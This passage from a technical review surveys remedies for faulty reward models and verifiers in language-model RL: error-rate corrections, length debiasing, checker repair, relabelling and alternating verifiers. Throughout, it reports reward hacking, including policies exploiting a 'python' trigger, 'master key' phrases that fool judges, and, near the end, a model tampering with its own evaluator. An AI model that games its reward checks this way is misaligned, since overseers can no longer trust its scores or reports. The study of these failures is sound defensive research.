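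Newer designs mostly reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including a shared network with multiple output layers, sets of small add-on weights, and a single model whose weights are the average of other models' weights. Sharing more of the network saves computation but probably makes the members' errors more alike. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

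### Corrections that use known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and someone has measured their rates, a formula can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two versions. The backward correction replaces the verdict $V$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{V - f_+}{1 - f_+ - f_-}$$

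With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, as with a perfect verifier. But individual rewards are more spread out, and the spread grows without limit as the denominator, Youden's $J$, approaches zero.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $f_-$. It gives an accepted response a weight of $f_-$ and a rejected one a weight of $f_- - 1$, here 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is zero for right answers and $-J$, here −0.7, for wrong ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which leaves more for right ones.

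Neither correction changes the average direction of learning if the error rates are the same for every prompt. The forward weight is the verdict minus a constant, which cancels as any offset does. The backward correction also multiplies the reward by $1/J$, and Egashira and colleagues describe the method as effectively a change in learning rate.

The size of the reward does matter when there is a KL penalty. In the earlier example with $J = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a policy that started at 10% accuracy could reach only 45%. The backward correction would restore the 94% that a clean verifier gives, but so would lowering $\lambda$ to 0.08.

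GRPO's scaling would cancel the backward correction, so Cai and colleagues bypass that scaling. With the forward weights, even a group of eight identical verdicts then produces an update, which may account for some of the gains. In their test with a real maths checker, they estimated the false negative rate by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. The forward correction raised each of four policies' average accuracy on six maths tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the flip rates of existing reward models from labelled data and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code.

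Both corrections assume that the error rates don't depend on the response. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption with a verifier that rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in formats such as decimals. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. Without a correction, training lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training raised it to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrections can therefore help with some systematic errors, at least when triggering those errors doesn't increase the policy's reward.

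The two corrections can't help with an exploitable error, because every accepted response gets the same value. If a verifier accepts any response that contains "python", a wrong answer with that word gets 1.14, the same as a right answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction also failed on incorrect answer keys that matched the policy's mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. None of the studies they reviewed had tried either correction against an exploitable false positive.

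### Subtracting a measured length effect

A developer who has measured a length bonus can take it out of the scores without retraining anything:

1. Estimate the bonus $\beta$ per word, either by padding responses without changing their content or by regressing the score's errors on length.
2. Replace each score with $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \cdot \text{length}(y)$.
3. Repeat the padding test on the new scores. The average change should be close to zero.
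4. Repeat it during training on the policy's latest responses, because the bonus may be larger or smaller at lengths that were rare at the start.

In the customer-service example, training added 0.8 undeserved points to the score by making responses longer. Subtracting the measured length bonus would cut that to at most about 0.1 points.

The estimate of length bias has to exclude the part of the length effect that reflects better quality. Suppose quality rises by 0.2 points per 100 words and the reward model adds 0.4 points of bias. A regression of the raw score on length gives a slope of 0.6. Subtracting all of it would make the reward model undervalue useful detail by 0.2 points per 100 words. A similar overcorrection may explain why several newer reward models penalised padding in Fein and colleagues' tests.

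### Training on pairs that differ in one attribute

Some biases are hard to express as a formula. A developer can instead add training pairs that consist of one answer with and without the attribute, such as an opening compliment, and label each pair a tie. For a difference in score of $d$, the Bradley-Terry loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

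It is smallest when $d = 0$, so training pushes the bonus towards zero.

The number of added pairs matters because the original data still counteract them. For example, if nothing else explained the 65.5% win rate of lists in the Skywork data, a reward model would learn a list bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. Adding an equal number of tied pairs would cut the bonus to 0.31, and adding four times as many would cut it to 0.12. Since people also liked the lists, the designer must first decide whether lists deserve any of that bonus.

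Pairs in which only the worse response has the attribute counter the bias more strongly than ties do. A similar approach works for verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge trained on truncated responses labelled as wrong. Its acceptance rate for "master keys", empty phrases that fool many judges, fell to 0.1%, but nobody had trained a policy against the judge.

This kind of data covers only attributes that someone thought of. If the editing also corrects typing errors, the tie label also trains the reward model to ignore typing errors.

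### Repairing the checker

A rule-based verifier allows more direct repairs. The developer collects verdicts that a trusted source disputes, groups them by cause, fixes the rule, and tests the new version on answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. The wrong answers are necessary because looser rules accept more of them. For example, the cascade that accepted answers above 10,000 that were off by one needs an exact comparison for whole numbers.

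A common way to reduce false negatives is to recheck rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a small language model that reviews only the answers the rules reject, improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Cai and colleagues also used TinyV, but rewarding the answers it accepted did worse than using the rules alone for three of their four policies, perhaps because TinyV also accepts some wrong answers. Its false positive rate is unreported. Replacing Math-Verify with xVerify, which was far more accurate on a fixed set of answers, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

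Repairs of test suites and graders have had clearer effects on the errors themselves:

- Fixing the 18 worst test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* would remove about half of the undeserved reward. Those errors had hardly affected the trained policy, however, so the repair may not improve it much.
- Hardening the graders of AI agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success on real tasks.
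- An automated repair loop fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total.

Gupta and Joshi, who collected these results, also report that when language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution, so automating the replacement trades false positives for false negatives.

### Relabelling the current policy's responses

The remedies so far require someone to know what the error is. Optimisation can do the searching instead, since it brings up responses that the reward model overrates. A developer can use this in rounds:

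1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a limited time.
2. Sample its new responses, including the ones with the highest scores.
3. Get trusted labels for them, ideally in pairs with ordinary responses to the same prompts.
4. Add the pairs to the old data, retrain the reward model and start the next round.

Model B shows why labels on best-of-64 winners are more useful than labels on additional random pairs. Only about two in 100 random pairs could reveal its rare flaw, whereas about 47 in 100 best-of-64 winners contain the flaw's trigger. After retraining removes the flaw, the average gain from best-of-64 rises from −0.51 to about 1.73.

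The next round may uncover a rarer flaw. A trigger that occurs in one response in 10,000 would appear in fewer than 1% of those winners, so each round needs more optimisation or more labels than the one before. Training must still include the old data, or the reward model may become less accurate on ordinary responses.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language model judge that is close to one round of this. The experimenters searched for tokens that made the judge accept wrong answers, then trained it to reject them. False positives during GRPO fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the eight collapses that occurred with the original judge recurred. A new search still found tokens that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

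Which examples are labeled can matter as much as how many. In another study in their review, a policy graded itself by majority vote. Trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the experimenters targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. But labels from the original annotators would reproduce the compliment bonus in every round.

### Alternating with a correct verifier

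Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier in place of their faulty ones at regular intervals during training. When they did this at one step in ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. When the trigger was "python", this slowed the collapse just slightly, and they had to use the correct verifier at every second step to prevent it.

The reason is probably the same as for the trigger that worked only part of the time. If the reward is correct on one step in ten, a wrong answer with the trigger still gets an average reward of 0.9, so training does little to discourage this easy trick. If the reward is correct on one step in two, the average falls to 0.5.

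The few training steps with correct rewards have more effect during a plateau. By then the faulty verifier's rewards are all tied, so only the steps with correct rewards still change the policy, and they reinforce right answers.

In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the false positive rate still rose to 1, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. That is harmless when the trigger is an opening word, but less so when it is flattery. The method also needs many trusted verdicts. A run of 500 steps with 256 responses each needs 12,800 verdicts if they are used at one step in ten, and 64,000 if they are used at one in two. A program can supply them for arithmetic, but for most tasks they would have to come from people or an expensive model.

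### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty and early stopping both make rare triggers harder to reach, but neither changes how the reward model scores responses. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a KL penalty doesn't directly address reward model errors.

For model B, the best stopping point is best-of-9, with a gain of 0.74. If the flaw were repaired, best-of-256 would gain 2.09. Stopping early avoids the loss but gives up most of the possible improvement. It also requires trusted ratings at regular intervals, since the score alone doesn't show when to stop.

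For random errors like model A's, these limits mostly do harm, because they cut off further improvement.

Another way to restrain the policy is to penalise signs of cheating in its internal activations. Gupta and Joshi describe applying such a penalty to Phi-4-mini, the model that could alter its own evaluator. The penalty cut cheating from 99.9% of responses to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%, although the model could still tamper with the evaluator.

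| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging judges or reward models | Errors that differ between them | Shared errors | One more model or judgement for each member |
| Ensemble with a cautious rule | The same, plus flaws that only some members have | Flaws that all members have | Several reward models, ideally with separate pretraining |
| Correction with known error rates | The weakening of the signal by random verifier errors, and some false negatives tied to format | Exploitable errors, and wrong keys that match the policy's mistakes | Labelled data to estimate the rates |
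| Subtracting a measured effect | One known bias, such as length | Unmeasured biases and scatter | Edited responses or ratings, with a risk of overcorrection |
| Pairs that differ in one attribute | Biases towards the chosen attributes | Biases nobody thought of | Many edited pairs and a new training run |
| Repairing the checker | The particular false positives or negatives found | Causes not yet found, and errors the repair adds | Auditing and sometimes slower verdicts |
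| Relabelling the current policy's responses | Errors that optimisation has exposed | Rarer triggers, and biases of the labellers | New trusted labels and retraining in every round |
| Alternating with a correct verifier | Plateaus at one step in ten, collapse at one in two | The faulty verifier's errors, and usually the trigger behaviour | Trusted verdicts on 10% to 50% of training steps |
| KL penalty or early stopping | None; both limit exploitation | All of them | Lost improvement, and trusted ratings to choose the limit |
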